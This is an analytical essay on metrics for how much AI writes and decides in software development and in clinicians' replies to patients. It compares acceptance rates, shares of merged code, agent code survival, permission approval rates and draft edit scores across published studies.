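| Google, March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues | 45% | Accepted, plus rejected if visible for at least 750 ms | 28.7% of accepted, typed and pasted characters; 70.6% without pasted ones |
| Meta, 2023, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* | 22% | Visible for at least 750 ms | 8% of characters, without large pastes |
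| Meta, 2024, Dunay and colleagues | 29% | Visible for over 750 ms | Accepted characters equal to 17% of characters typed by the user |
| GitHub, 2022, Ziegler and colleagues | 27% | All completions shown | None given |
| JetBrains, 2026, de Moor and colleagues | 31% | All completions shown | Only relative changes given |

GitHub's more recent publications report improvements over earlier versions rather than absolute acceptance rates. *The road to better completions* (2025) announced a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters, and the 2026 report on the unified model also compares new versions with old ones. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions.

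Someone who tracked only the acceptance rate at Google would have missed most of the growth in the model's share of the code. Between the 2022 report and March 2025, the acceptance rate rose by a factor of 1.8, while the model's share rose by a factor of 11. The average accepted completion also grew from 21 characters to 62, a factor of three. Together, these two increases explain a factor of a bit over five, so about another factor of two must come from elsewhere. Google may have shown more suggestions for each line of code, or the two publications may have counted code differently.

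Google's two shares for March 2025 imply that, of every 100 characters counted, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Google excluded full-file pastes and any paste of 1,000 characters or more. Its engineers thus typed fewer than half as many characters as they accepted, but we can't tell from these figures who composed most of the code, because most of it was pasted, and pasted code may come from the programmer's own earlier work or from a chatbot.

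The 50% figure from 2024 is probably defined more like the 70.6% figure than the 28.7% figure. If it were defined like the 28.7% figure, the model's share would have fallen by almost half while the acceptance rate rose and suggestions got longer.

Meta's 17% compares accepted characters with those "typed by the user". If the typed characters don't include the accepted ones, accepted characters make up only 14.5% of the combined total. The "ratio of completed code" in *Mellum* (2025), a paper on JetBrains's completion model, also counts text from the editor's older built-in completion.

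Some comparisons of acceptance rates mix different units. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that engineers at Meta accepted 25.5% of the fixes that an AI agent published for broken tests, and compares this with rates of 22% and 21% for completions. The paper points out that suggesting a whole fix is harder than suggesting a completion, but approving a fix is also very different from pressing Tab to accept a completion.

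### One day's work under eight formulas

A hypothetical log shows how much the definitions can differ. A programmer opens a file of 14,500 characters. That day she sees 100 completions, 20 of which disappear within 750 milliseconds. She accepts 24 of the others, which add 1,200 characters. She also types 1,800 characters and pastes 3,000. Before the day ends, she deletes 300 of the accepted characters and 200 of those she typed, which leaves 20,000 characters in the file.

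| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions over all shown | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Accepted suggestions over those visible for at least 750 ms | 24 / 80 | 30% |
| Accepted characters over characters typed by hand | 1,200 / 1,800 | 67% |
| Accepted characters over accepted and typed characters | 1,200 / 3,000 | 40% |
| Accepted characters over accepted, typed and pasted characters | 1,200 / 6,000 | 20% |
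| Surviving accepted characters over all surviving new characters | 900 / 5,500 | 16% |
| Accepted characters over characters in the final file | 1,200 / 20,000 | 6% |
| Surviving accepted characters over characters in the final file | 900 / 20,000 | 4.5% |

All eight results are correct, so a company could say that its AI wrote 40% of the day's code if it wanted to impress investors, or that AI accounts for under 5% of the file if it was nervous.

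None of the formulas accounts for what the code does. Perhaps 23 of the accepted completions finished lines the programmer had already worked out, while the other determined how the program rounds customers' bills. If she hadn't thought about rounding, that completion may have settled the most important question of the day, so premise 4 is wrong to treat accepted units as equally important. Every row of the table would be the same if she had typed the rounding rule herself and accepted some other completion of the same length.

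### The argument over whether to keep the metric

Many people who measure engineering work for a living now criticize acceptance rates. In DX's *AI acceptance rate* (2025), Laura Tacho compares the metric to counting lines of code, an old measure of programmers' output that is "easy to measure, easy to misuse". She thinks it is still useful when a company is evaluating a tool, but that it can't be used to judge long-term impact or business results. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog told LeadDev that developers who feel pressure to look efficient may accept suggestions just to keep the rate up.

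In *The Golden Metrics*, an undated post from the coding assistant maker Codeium, Nick objects that companies can raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer or shorter suggestions. He proposes counting accepted characters per opportunity, where an opportunity is any editing action after which the tool could have made a suggestion. The formula multiplies the acceptance rate by how often the tool attempts a suggestion, how often the attempt reaches the developer and how long the accepted suggestions are. Codeium once tested a larger model that raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points, but it was slower, so fewer suggestions appeared in time. The company judged that this outweighed the gain.

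Nick's claim that nobody can game this measure seems too optimistic, because the measure counts characters when the developer accepts them. A tool could improve its score with long suggestions that people accept and then cut down. Codeium's own figures show a gap between accepted and committed code. Its score was 1.27 characters per opportunity. If every human action added one character and everything stayed, the AI would have written 1.27 out of every 2.27 characters, or 56%, but Codeium measured 44.6% in newly committed code. Nick explains that people edit and delete what they accept, and that some code comes from other sources.

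Sabrina Farmer of GitLab defended the metric to LeadDev, saying that it lets buyers compare tools fairly. That is hard to accept when a filter alone can raise the rate by a third or more. Ziegler and colleagues make the more modest and more convincing claim that the rate is good enough for "coarse-grained monitoring" of a system. If a company changes nothing else and the rate drops sharply after a model update, something has probably gone wrong.

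A company comparing acceptance rates should check that the same people are using the tool. Among American Copilot users, the acceptance rate was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, mostly because people who did much of their work at weekends accepted more suggestions in general.

Pressure to accept suggestions would make the acceptance rate an even less reliable sign of who decides. Some developers might press Tab to meet a target and then delete the code, which would leave the system with very little authority. Others might keep the code without reading it, which would give the system real authority over that code. The acceptance rate would be equally high in both cases.

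### What developers do after accepting

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed accepted completions through later versions of the file. Their dataset, DECODE, comes from an extension to a popular code editor that saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. It contains 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers, covering the editing histories of 5,831 completions.

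Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. In 21% of the histories, the first edit removed the completion. Most of the remaining completions survived largely intact, and relatively few were half rewritten. In 36% of cases, developers' own additions made up less than 5% of the final code.

The researchers classified the edits with a language model, which had agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample. Of the edited versions, 56% changed what the code does, 14% improved its quality, for instance by fixing syntax or adding comments, 10% customised details such as variable names, and 9% removed the completion. These are shares of saved versions, not of completions, so a completion edited twenty times counts far more than one edited once.

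These numbers may not hold for all code completion. DECODE includes only accepted completions, from people who had agreed to share their code. Three quarters of the pairs are in Python. The completions came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, which are weak by current standards. Their median length was nine lines, so there was more to get wrong than in a typical single-line suggestion.

To match later code to the original completion, the researchers kept a later version only if an automatic score rated it similar enough to the original, with an exception for complete deletions. This is a reasonable way to exclude unrelated code, but it can drop versions in which a developer had rewritten most of a completion. The pattern of keeping or deleting nearly everything may therefore be weaker in reality than in the data. Cleaning also reduced the pool from about 4,000 developers to about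 1,000, and those who remained may not be typical.

"Abandoned" also seems to cover more than deletion. Of the 5,831 histories, 4,710 ended with some code left, so 19% ended with none. The rest of the 31% may include code that developers disabled by turning it into comments.

Still, two other sources give similar figures. In the Copilot study, 24% of accepted completions were gone or substantially changed after ten minutes. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, the acceptance rate fell from 65.9% to 49.1% when the researchers counted only suggestions that users had edited by less than half, which excluded about a quarter of accepted suggestions.

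Premise 1, that what a person accepts stays in the output, is therefore false for roughly a quarter to a third of accepted completions in these three datasets. If the same held elsewhere, an acceptance rate of 30% would mean that only 20% to 23% of suggestions shown were still largely in place soon afterwards. This error is substantial, but a company can correct it by checking the file again later.

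Surviving text is still an imperfect measure of what the system decided, because a small edit can change a great deal. If a programmer changes "less than" to "at most" in a rule about who qualifies for a discount, she alters only one or two characters. Nearly all of the rule would count as the machine's in a survival rate, although she decided that people exactly at the limit get the discount.

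## Surviving code and the machine's share when agents write it

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a project's files, editing them and running commands, so it can take many steps after a single instruction. A programmer might ask for a login page and come back to changes in nine files. She can ask for corrections until she is satisfied, then commit the result. Many teams then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, and a colleague may review the change before it is merged.

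The acceptance rate is hard to define when an agent writes the code. With a code completion, the developer either presses Tab or doesn't. With an agent, she may approve eleven requests to run commands, reject the first version of the code, and keep the second. That could count as one acceptance out of one (the task), one out of two (the versions), or twelve out of thirteen (the versions and the requests).

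### The share of code that AI wrote

AI companies now like to announce what share of their code AI writes. The counting problem is probably one reason, since a company can calculate AI's share of merged code no matter how many attempts each change took. The share also makes a better headline because it has grown much faster than acceptance rates, as at Google between 2022 and 2025.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's figure was 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, EconoTimes reports. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025.

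Anthropic's percentage is a share of merged code, while Google's is a share of new code that its engineers approved. Sonar's also includes code that people wrote with a lot of AI help, and it is based on their own estimates. Google's 50% for autumn 2025 matches the figure Google Research published in 2024 for characters written with the help of code completion alone. Unless AI's share stayed the same for more than a year, the two figures measure different things.

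The machine's share of code can rise from almost nothing to 80% without people writing fewer lines. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all her own, and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of those, she still writes 160 herself, more than before. The real number is probably below 160, because Claude's share is above 80% and Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing rather than typing.

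### What reaches the commit

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each session and records whether the agent or a person wrote each committed line. In the September 2026 version of the data, agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average, but in two thirds of sessions the agent wrote either none of the committed code or practically all of it.

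| Kind of session | Share of sessions | Committed lines written by the agent | Agent's lines that reached the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.0% | None | Not applicable |
| Collaborative | 33.9% | Some, but under 99% | 55.9% |
| "Vibe coding" | 41.1% | 99% or more | 65.0% |

The last kind is growing quickly, from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

Premise 3, that the person decided what she typed, can be false in the human-only sessions. Developers used the agent in those sessions to explain code, track down bugs and manage versions, so the agent may have worked out why a program crashed even if the developer typed the fix.

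Across collaborative and vibe-coding sessions combined, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit. Papers that rely on the first release of the data, from April 2026, report 44.3%. Better agents may not explain the whole increase, because the newer release has more than three times as many sessions and a smaller share of them come from Anthropic's Claude Code (69%, down from 85%).

Baumann and colleagues call the 59.4% "coding efficiency" and report a separate survival rate of 65.4%. Only the efficiency calculation includes lines that the agent itself replaced. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the developer commits 60 of the resulting 100. Efficiency is 60 out of the 120 lines written, or 50%, while the survival rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

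Developers threw away 29.8% of the lines agents wrote and rewrote under 3% by hand, while the agents overwrote 8.1%. Baumann and colleagues explain that agents typically overwrite their own code after a user has objected and told them to do it again. The log then shows the agent replacing its own lines, even though a person decided that the first version was wrong, so someone who measured edit distance would wrongly conclude that people hardly correct agents.

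Some of these survival figures are likely to be too high, because a session never enters the data if the developer gives up on it and commits nothing. Baumann and colleagues could also match lines to commits unambiguously in only 48% of sessions. The figures would be too low if deleted code came back in another form, but this error seems small. When they checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had not come back in any form. The developers are early adopters who chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of sessions come from the project that makes Entire.

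Developers kept more of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions (65.0%) than in collaborative ones (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues say the difference may reflect "genuinely better-targeted agent output" but could equally reflect "lower user scrutiny".

Their other results don't settle the matter. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in collaborative ones. Less checking by people could explain the difference, but agents may also write more weaknesses than people do, no matter how carefully anyone checks. A single rule about outside scripts also accounts for a third of the findings.

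However, users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts in every kind of session, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. If we also count interruptions, they resisted in half of all turns. People who had stopped looking at the output wouldn't object this often, though these users may have noticed only what broke on screen. The count is rough, because the language model that labelled the prompts agreed with human labels 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback.

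### Deciding by instruction

Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user behaved. An "expert nitpicker" has a stable goal, gives precise technical instructions and corrects details of the agent's work. A "vague requester" describes the goal broadly and leaves many of the decisions to the agent. Expert nitpickers were the most common type even in vibe coding, at 36.7% of vibe coding sessions. So in roughly 15% of all sessions, the agent wrote practically every line while a person told it in detail what the code had to do.

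In an invented example, two developers each ask an agent to add late fees to a library's lending software. The first specifies that fees start after three days, never exceed the price of the book and don't build up while the library is closed. The agent's first version charges for closed days, so she tells it to fix that. The second developer types "add late fees" and commits whatever the agent returns. By coincidence, both end up with the same 200 lines of code.

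The machine share is 100% in both cases, but the first developer decided nearly everything a borrower would notice, while the second decided only that there would be fees and left the rest to the agent. Premise 2, that the system decided whatever the person accepted from it, is badly wrong about the first developer and roughly right about the second. A smaller share of the agent's lines reached the commit for the first developer, because her correction made the agent rewrite some of them.

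The agent still made many decisions in the first developer's case, such as how to store and calculate the fees. Some of those may matter later, for instance if the calculation is too slow for a large library. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to count both planning decisions, which concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, which concern matters like which files to change and what code to write. The company had a model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute each decision to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

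The person's overall share depends on how many decisions of each kind there are and how much each kind matters. In a session with 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, a user with these average shares would make 3.5 planning decisions and 4 execution decisions, or 30% of the total. If each planning decision matters four times as much as an execution decision, the user's share rises to 45%. The right weight can't be determined from the transcripts and must vary from project to project.

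Attributing a decision to the user can also overstate her role. A separate study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that when Claude stopped of its own accord, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of such stops. A user who picks the second of three options has made a planning decision, but Claude drew up the list. Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, she can type a fourth option, but she has to think of it first. Baumann and colleagues were stricter, instructing their classifier to label users who mostly confirmed things or picked options as vague requesters.

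Both teams rely on a model to interpret long transcripts. The model Baumann and colleagues used to classify users by type matched human labels in 69 out of 100 cases, and they advise against taking its labels at face value. The 36.7% is therefore approximate, but only a very large error would justify equating vibe coding with leaving the decisions to the machine.

The amount of work an agent does between instructions also doesn't show who is in charge, because a long run can follow either detailed instructions from an expert or a request that gives little direction. Anthropic found that one prompt from a user it rated a novice typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. But Claude also took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 where the user made over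 80% of the execution decisions.

### What an approval covers

Agents produce one statistic that resembles an acceptance rate, the share of their requests that users approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

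These rates come from the same product but differ because the approvals cover different things. Someone who approves a plan agrees to how Claude intends the program to work, while someone who allows a command to run agrees only to one step, often a harmless one such as listing the files in a folder. If a session contained one plan and fifty permission requests, the combined acceptance rate would be about 96%, which would hide how often plans are rejected. The combined rate is seriously misleading here because it relies on premise 4, that accepted units matter equally.

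SWE-chat contains a similar pattern. Finishing a plan and asking to begin makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was Claude's last action before 14.7% of the turns that users cut short. People seem to step in when the agent is about to turn a plan into code, while changing course is still easy.

Anthropic believes that many users approve commands by reflex. It published the 97% approval rate to argue for replacing these approvals with an automated check, but the suspicion is reasonable. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Still, a careful user would also approve about 97% of requests if nearly all of them were harmless.

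Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans for individuals and teams. A second model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user is asked to approve actions again. Otherwise, she does not approve or refuse them, so a log of approvals from such a session records the second model's decisions rather than the user's.

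People who approve fewer actions individually may still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step in advance.

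The reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise in interruptions may also have more mundane causes. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt, and people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who began. Whatever the cause, counting approvals would suggest that experienced users had handed over more control in their sessions, even though they were intervening more often.

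The final approval, which merges the change, covers everything the agent did. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare those that had adopted coding agents with those that had not yet. After adoption, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision before merging. Some human decisions in these firms had apparently moved from writing code to reviewing it. By contrast, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a finding that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects have no recorded human review.

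### How long merged code lasts

If people merge agents' code without much review, they might have to replace it soon. Several teams have therefore compared how long agents' and humans' lines of code stay unmodified after a merge. Some found that agents' code lasts longer, while others found that it lasts about as long or is changed sooner.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, asked how much of this disagreement comes from differences in measurement. They ran 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines, taken from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, varying nine choices that every such study has to make. These include how to track a line that someone moves, whether a spacing change counts as a modification, and how many months to wait.

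One of these choices is whether to count third-party code that a developer has copied into the project. Such files made up 34% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines, and when someone updates the copy, every line in it can change at once. In the team's earlier study of the same pull requests, people or agents had modified 30% of human lines by the end of 2025 without these files, and 50% with them. The figure for agents' lines was 23% either way. Including the copied files would make human code look very short-lived, mostly because of code that nobody on the project wrote.

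Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code under almost all the choices, though the size of the difference varied. The result for Devin, an agent to which developers hand whole tasks, depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in one project tend to change together, as when a team rewrites a whole module. Once the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. When they compared code within the same project, they found no difference.

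They also re-ran the designs of five published studies on their own data, and a single changed choice was enough to alter each result.

Even a well-measured survival rate is weak evidence of who decided what the code does. A line may last because it was right or because nobody has looked at it since. It may also be removed because the project needed a new feature, even if nothing was wrong with it. The label "agent" is also imprecise. In an earlier study, the team audited 325 pull requests that the dataset credits to agents and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 89% of them, including 22% in which people had made some too.

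### Who fixes it

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests from five agents to see who fixed them. Within 30 days, 4.5% had received a verified fix. The researchers verified fixes with a language model and checked its judgments against human ones. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. The agent that wrote the original change made 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work and people made 27.4%, and the researchers conclude that agents "largely finish their own job".

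Other results seem to contradict this. Rahman and colleagues found, for every unit and time window they used, that people make most of the changes to agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues themselves cite a study of 508 agent-generated files in which people authored 83.2% of all commits.

The findings can all be true, because a fix is only one kind of modification. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted pull requests that repaired a specific change an agent had made. The study of 508 files counted every commit, including those that added features. If an agent repairs its own bug in one commit and people then extend the file in five more, the agent has done all the fixing, but people have made five of the six commits.

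The records also depend on who signs a commit. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined the contents of pull requests, they had to leave out OpenAI's agent Codex, because it commits under the developer's own name and fewer than 2% of its commits carry any mark of the agent. They acknowledge that they counted changes by who committed or marked them rather than by who wrote them.

The one who wrote a fix is not necessarily the one who decided on it. A developer may notice that the library's software charges for days when the library is closed and tell the agent exactly how to correct it. The record then shows an agent repairing its own work. If she instead lets the agent find and solve the problem but commits the result herself, without marking it as the agent's work, the record shows a human fix.

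## Use and edit rates of AI-drafted replies to patients

A clinician is responsible for the reply she sends to a patient, even if a language model drafted it, so hospitals know who approved each reply. Researchers mostly estimate how much of a reply came from the model by measuring how often clinicians start from the draft and how much of it they change before sending.

### From the patient's message to the reply

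*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) describes how the drafting software works at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The software is made by Epic, an American supplier of patient record systems, and many American hospitals use a similar version. An inexpensive model first classifies the patient's message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, to which the software adds details from the patient's record, such as age, allergies and current medication. OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes the draft.

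The clinician sees the draft before she chooses whether to start from it or from a blank reply, so the draft can affect even a reply she types from scratch. If she starts from the draft, the software opens it for editing and doesn't let her send it straight away.

Many drafts never lead to a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) studied 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Some messages, such as a thank-you, need no answer. But whether to answer can be the most important decision about a message, and use rates don't measure that decision.

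### How often clinicians start from the draft

The 2023 pilot at an American academic medical center had a use rate of 20%. This is the average of the participants' individual rates, so each clinician counts equally, however many messages they answered. Suppose one clinician starts from the draft in 5 of 10 replies and another in 19 of 190. Their rates are 50% and 10%, which average 30%, but together they started from the draft in 24 of 200 replies, or 12%.

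In the pilot, the average clinician sent 59.4 replies for which a draft was available and started from the draft in 8.6 of them. Pooling the replies lowers the use rate from 20% to 14.5%. Clinicians started from a draft in 11% of all replies, including those for which the software offered none.

The gap is especially wide for the pilot's gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice practitioners. Their individual rates average 24%, but they used the draft in an average of only 1.1 of 12.9 replies, or 8.5%. The ten gastroenterology nurses, 6% of the participants, used it 45 times each and accounted for about a third of all the drafts used.

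A hospital can use the average to see how willing its staff are to use the tool. The pooled rate is more useful for judging who decides because it counts each reply once.

In the New York study, the use rate was 19.4%. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes this as a share of the cases where the software showed a draft. Only a fifth of all messages got a reply, so if the rate is a share of replies, only about 4% of all drafts were used to start one. The rate can hardly be a share of all messages, because nearly every reply would then have begun from a draft.

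The New York rate rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, after the hospital refined its prompts. Mandal and colleagues also found that physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A hospital could therefore raise its use rate by shortening the drafts, even if its physicians were no more willing to let the model make medical decisions.

*An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a higher mean rate of 38% from a pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties. The rate was 43% for clinicians and 33% for scheduling staff.

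*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists two other pilots in working hospitals. English and colleagues found a use rate of 12%. Afshar and colleagues found a rate of 17.5% among 27 physicians and 35.8% at a later follow-up, after 17 nurses had joined. If the physicians' rate had stayed the same and everyone had sent the same number of replies, a rate of 65% among the nurses would explain the whole increase.

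| Study | Participants | Use rate |
|---|---|---|
| American pilot, 2023 | 162 clinicians | 20% as a mean of individual rates, 14.5% pooled |
| Mandal and colleagues | 75 healthcare professionals | 19.4%, up from 12% to 20% after prompt changes |
| *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* | 323 clinicians and support staff | 38% as a mean |
| English and colleagues | 119 nurses, medical assistants, physicians and other practitioners | 12% |
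| Afshar and colleagues | 27 physicians, later also 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 100 clinicians | 58% pooled |

Groningen's rate stands out, possibly because clinicians there had to complete an online course to get access, so those with no interest in AI drafts may never have joined. The American pilot with the 20% rate enrolled everyone in two divisions and let them opt out. The Groningen clinicians also sent only about nine replies each in 16 weeks, so the novelty may not have worn off.

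All these figures come from 2023 and 2024. The American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* notes that Epic's pilot has since grown into broad rollouts at many health systems, where the drafts and the clinicians' habits may differ.

### Word overlap and edit distance

A use rate doesn't measure how much clinicians edit a draft after they click to use it. To measure that, researchers compare the draft with the reply the clinician sends, usually by counting words. Suppose the model drafts this 20-word reply to a patient called Anna: "Dear Anna, thank you so much for your message. Please take 10 mg with food now and come in today."

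The Groningen team interprets ROUGE-1 as the share of the draft's words that reappear in the final reply. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the final reply's words that also occur in the draft. The full BLEU formula lowers the score if the final reply is shorter than the draft, but the table leaves this out. Edit distance is counted here in words.

| The clinician's change | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 | Edit distance |
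|---|---|---|---|
| "10 mg" becomes "20 mg" | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| "come in today" becomes "wait" | 85% | 94% | 3 |
| "now" and "today" swap places | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| The first sentence becomes "Hi Anna." | 60% | 92% | 8 |

Doubling the dose takes one edit and telling Anna to wait takes three, but shortening the greeting takes eight. In the third row, Anna should come in immediately instead of at some point today, but both overlap scores are still perfect because they ignore word order.

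At Groningen, clinicians began 529 of 919 replies from the draft, which gives the 58%. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some clinicians had clicked the wrong button and then deleted the text, so they also counted how many of these replies had a BLEU-1 score of at least 0.1, which they describe as a 10% match. Only 227 did, or 43% of the replies begun from a draft and 25% of all replies. The median ROUGE-1 score among these 227 was 0.86, so clinicians who kept the draft typically kept most of it.

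The scores for the other 302 replies are hard to reconcile. Their median ROUGE-1 score of 0.58 suggests that clinicians kept over half of the draft's words, but their median BLEU-1 score of 0.01 suggests that they kept almost none. The scores' different denominators alone can't explain such a large gap. The median draft in this group had 50 words and the median reply had 37. If 58% of a 50-word draft survived, the reply would contain 29 of its words. BLEU-1 would then be 29 out of 37, or 0.78, before the penalty for short replies and about 0.55 after it.

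The software may have scored phrases as well as single words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used NLTK, a programming toolkit whose default BLEU setting also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. That score falls almost to zero when two texts share many words but no phrases. This is a guess, because the team describes its scores as based on single words and doesn't explain the gap.

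The share of replies that kept a substantial part of the draft could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 58%. The time clinicians took suggests that wrong clicks aren't the main explanation for the 302. These clinicians took a median of 54 seconds to begin replying, about as long as other users of drafts, while those who chose a blank reply took 34 seconds. If most of them had meant to choose a blank reply, they would probably have started about as quickly as that group. They then spent longer writing than either other group, so many may have chosen the draft on purpose and reworked it heavily.

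The study also reports a percentage of "words adjusted", but this is only the difference in length between the draft and the reply. If a clinician replaced all 50 words of a draft with 50 others, the figure would be 0%.

Even the ranking of specialties depends on the measure. Gynecologists began more of their replies from the draft than nephrologists did (69% versus 44%), but a smaller share of all their replies passed the 10% threshold (about 19% versus about 30%).

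### How many drafts need no edits

Clinicians in live pilots rarely send AI drafts unedited. Hu and colleagues report that only 2.6% of drafts in Afshar and colleagues' pilot were used with few or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds a nearly universal need for edits in such pilots.

Tests outside daily practice give much higher figures. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate drafts for 51 messages that called for clinical judgment. Epic's software wrote some of the drafts. Two systems run by the hospital wrote the others, looking up relevant information in the patient's records and then drafting a reply with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians, who didn't know which system had written each draft, judged that about 28% of Epic's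 drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the others.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery. When they could edit AI drafts directly, they left 76% unchanged.

Drafts probably look more finished in the tests than they would in practice. Raters don't have to deal with the patient afterwards, and the eye surgeons were answering general questions rather than writing to someone whose history they knew. Raters also disagree about what needs editing. The clinicians in Cao and colleagues' study agreed only modestly about overall quality and even less about whether a draft was correct.

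Still, the difference between 28% and 70% complicates the use of edit rates as evidence of deference, because the same six people judged the same messages and only the drafting system changed. A hospital that switched systems might therefore see edits fall sharply even if its clinicians read as carefully as before. Over time they might also read less carefully, since Aghion and Tirole's model predicts less checking when proposals are good, but a fall in edits alone can't show whether they do.

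### Small edits with large consequences

Premise 4 is that accepted units matter equally. If that were true of the words in a reply, the number of words a clinician keeps would measure how much she left to the model, and in Anna's case, eight edits to a greeting would matter more than one edit to a dose.

The content of the kept text also depends on the hospital's prompts. Groningen instructed its model not to give medical advice, to comply with European rules on medical devices. A clinician there could keep 86% of a draft and still make nearly all the medical decisions herself, because the draft contained few.

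The instruction evidently didn't remove every clinical judgment. In an example published by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, a patient who has had a stomach virus asks about sending in a stool sample. The draft recommends waiting three weeks, but the clinician advises four and adds what she might do if the result is high. She rewrote almost the whole message, so an edit score would show a large change. If she had only replaced "three" with "four", the recommended wait would have been the same, but the edit distance would have been one word.

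A decision can also pass to the model when a clinician edits nothing. One surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study read a draft telling patients they could wash their hair in the bath one week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". The edit distance was zero, and the patient would have received the model's recommendation instead of his.

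The surgeons' most common edit was deletion. Across the two conditions in which they revised drafts, they made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. Some of the corrections were short but important. When asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, the model had answered no, and one surgeon changed the answer to yes.

The answers the surgeons wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters. When they had a draft they could edit directly, their final answers averaged 335 characters, and most were unchanged drafts. Much of the text they kept was therefore detail they would not have bothered to type, and it raises the AI's share of the words whether or not it matters to the patient. The extra detail may well have helped patients, though. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the answers written with drafts as more accurate, more complete and less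 likely to cause harm.

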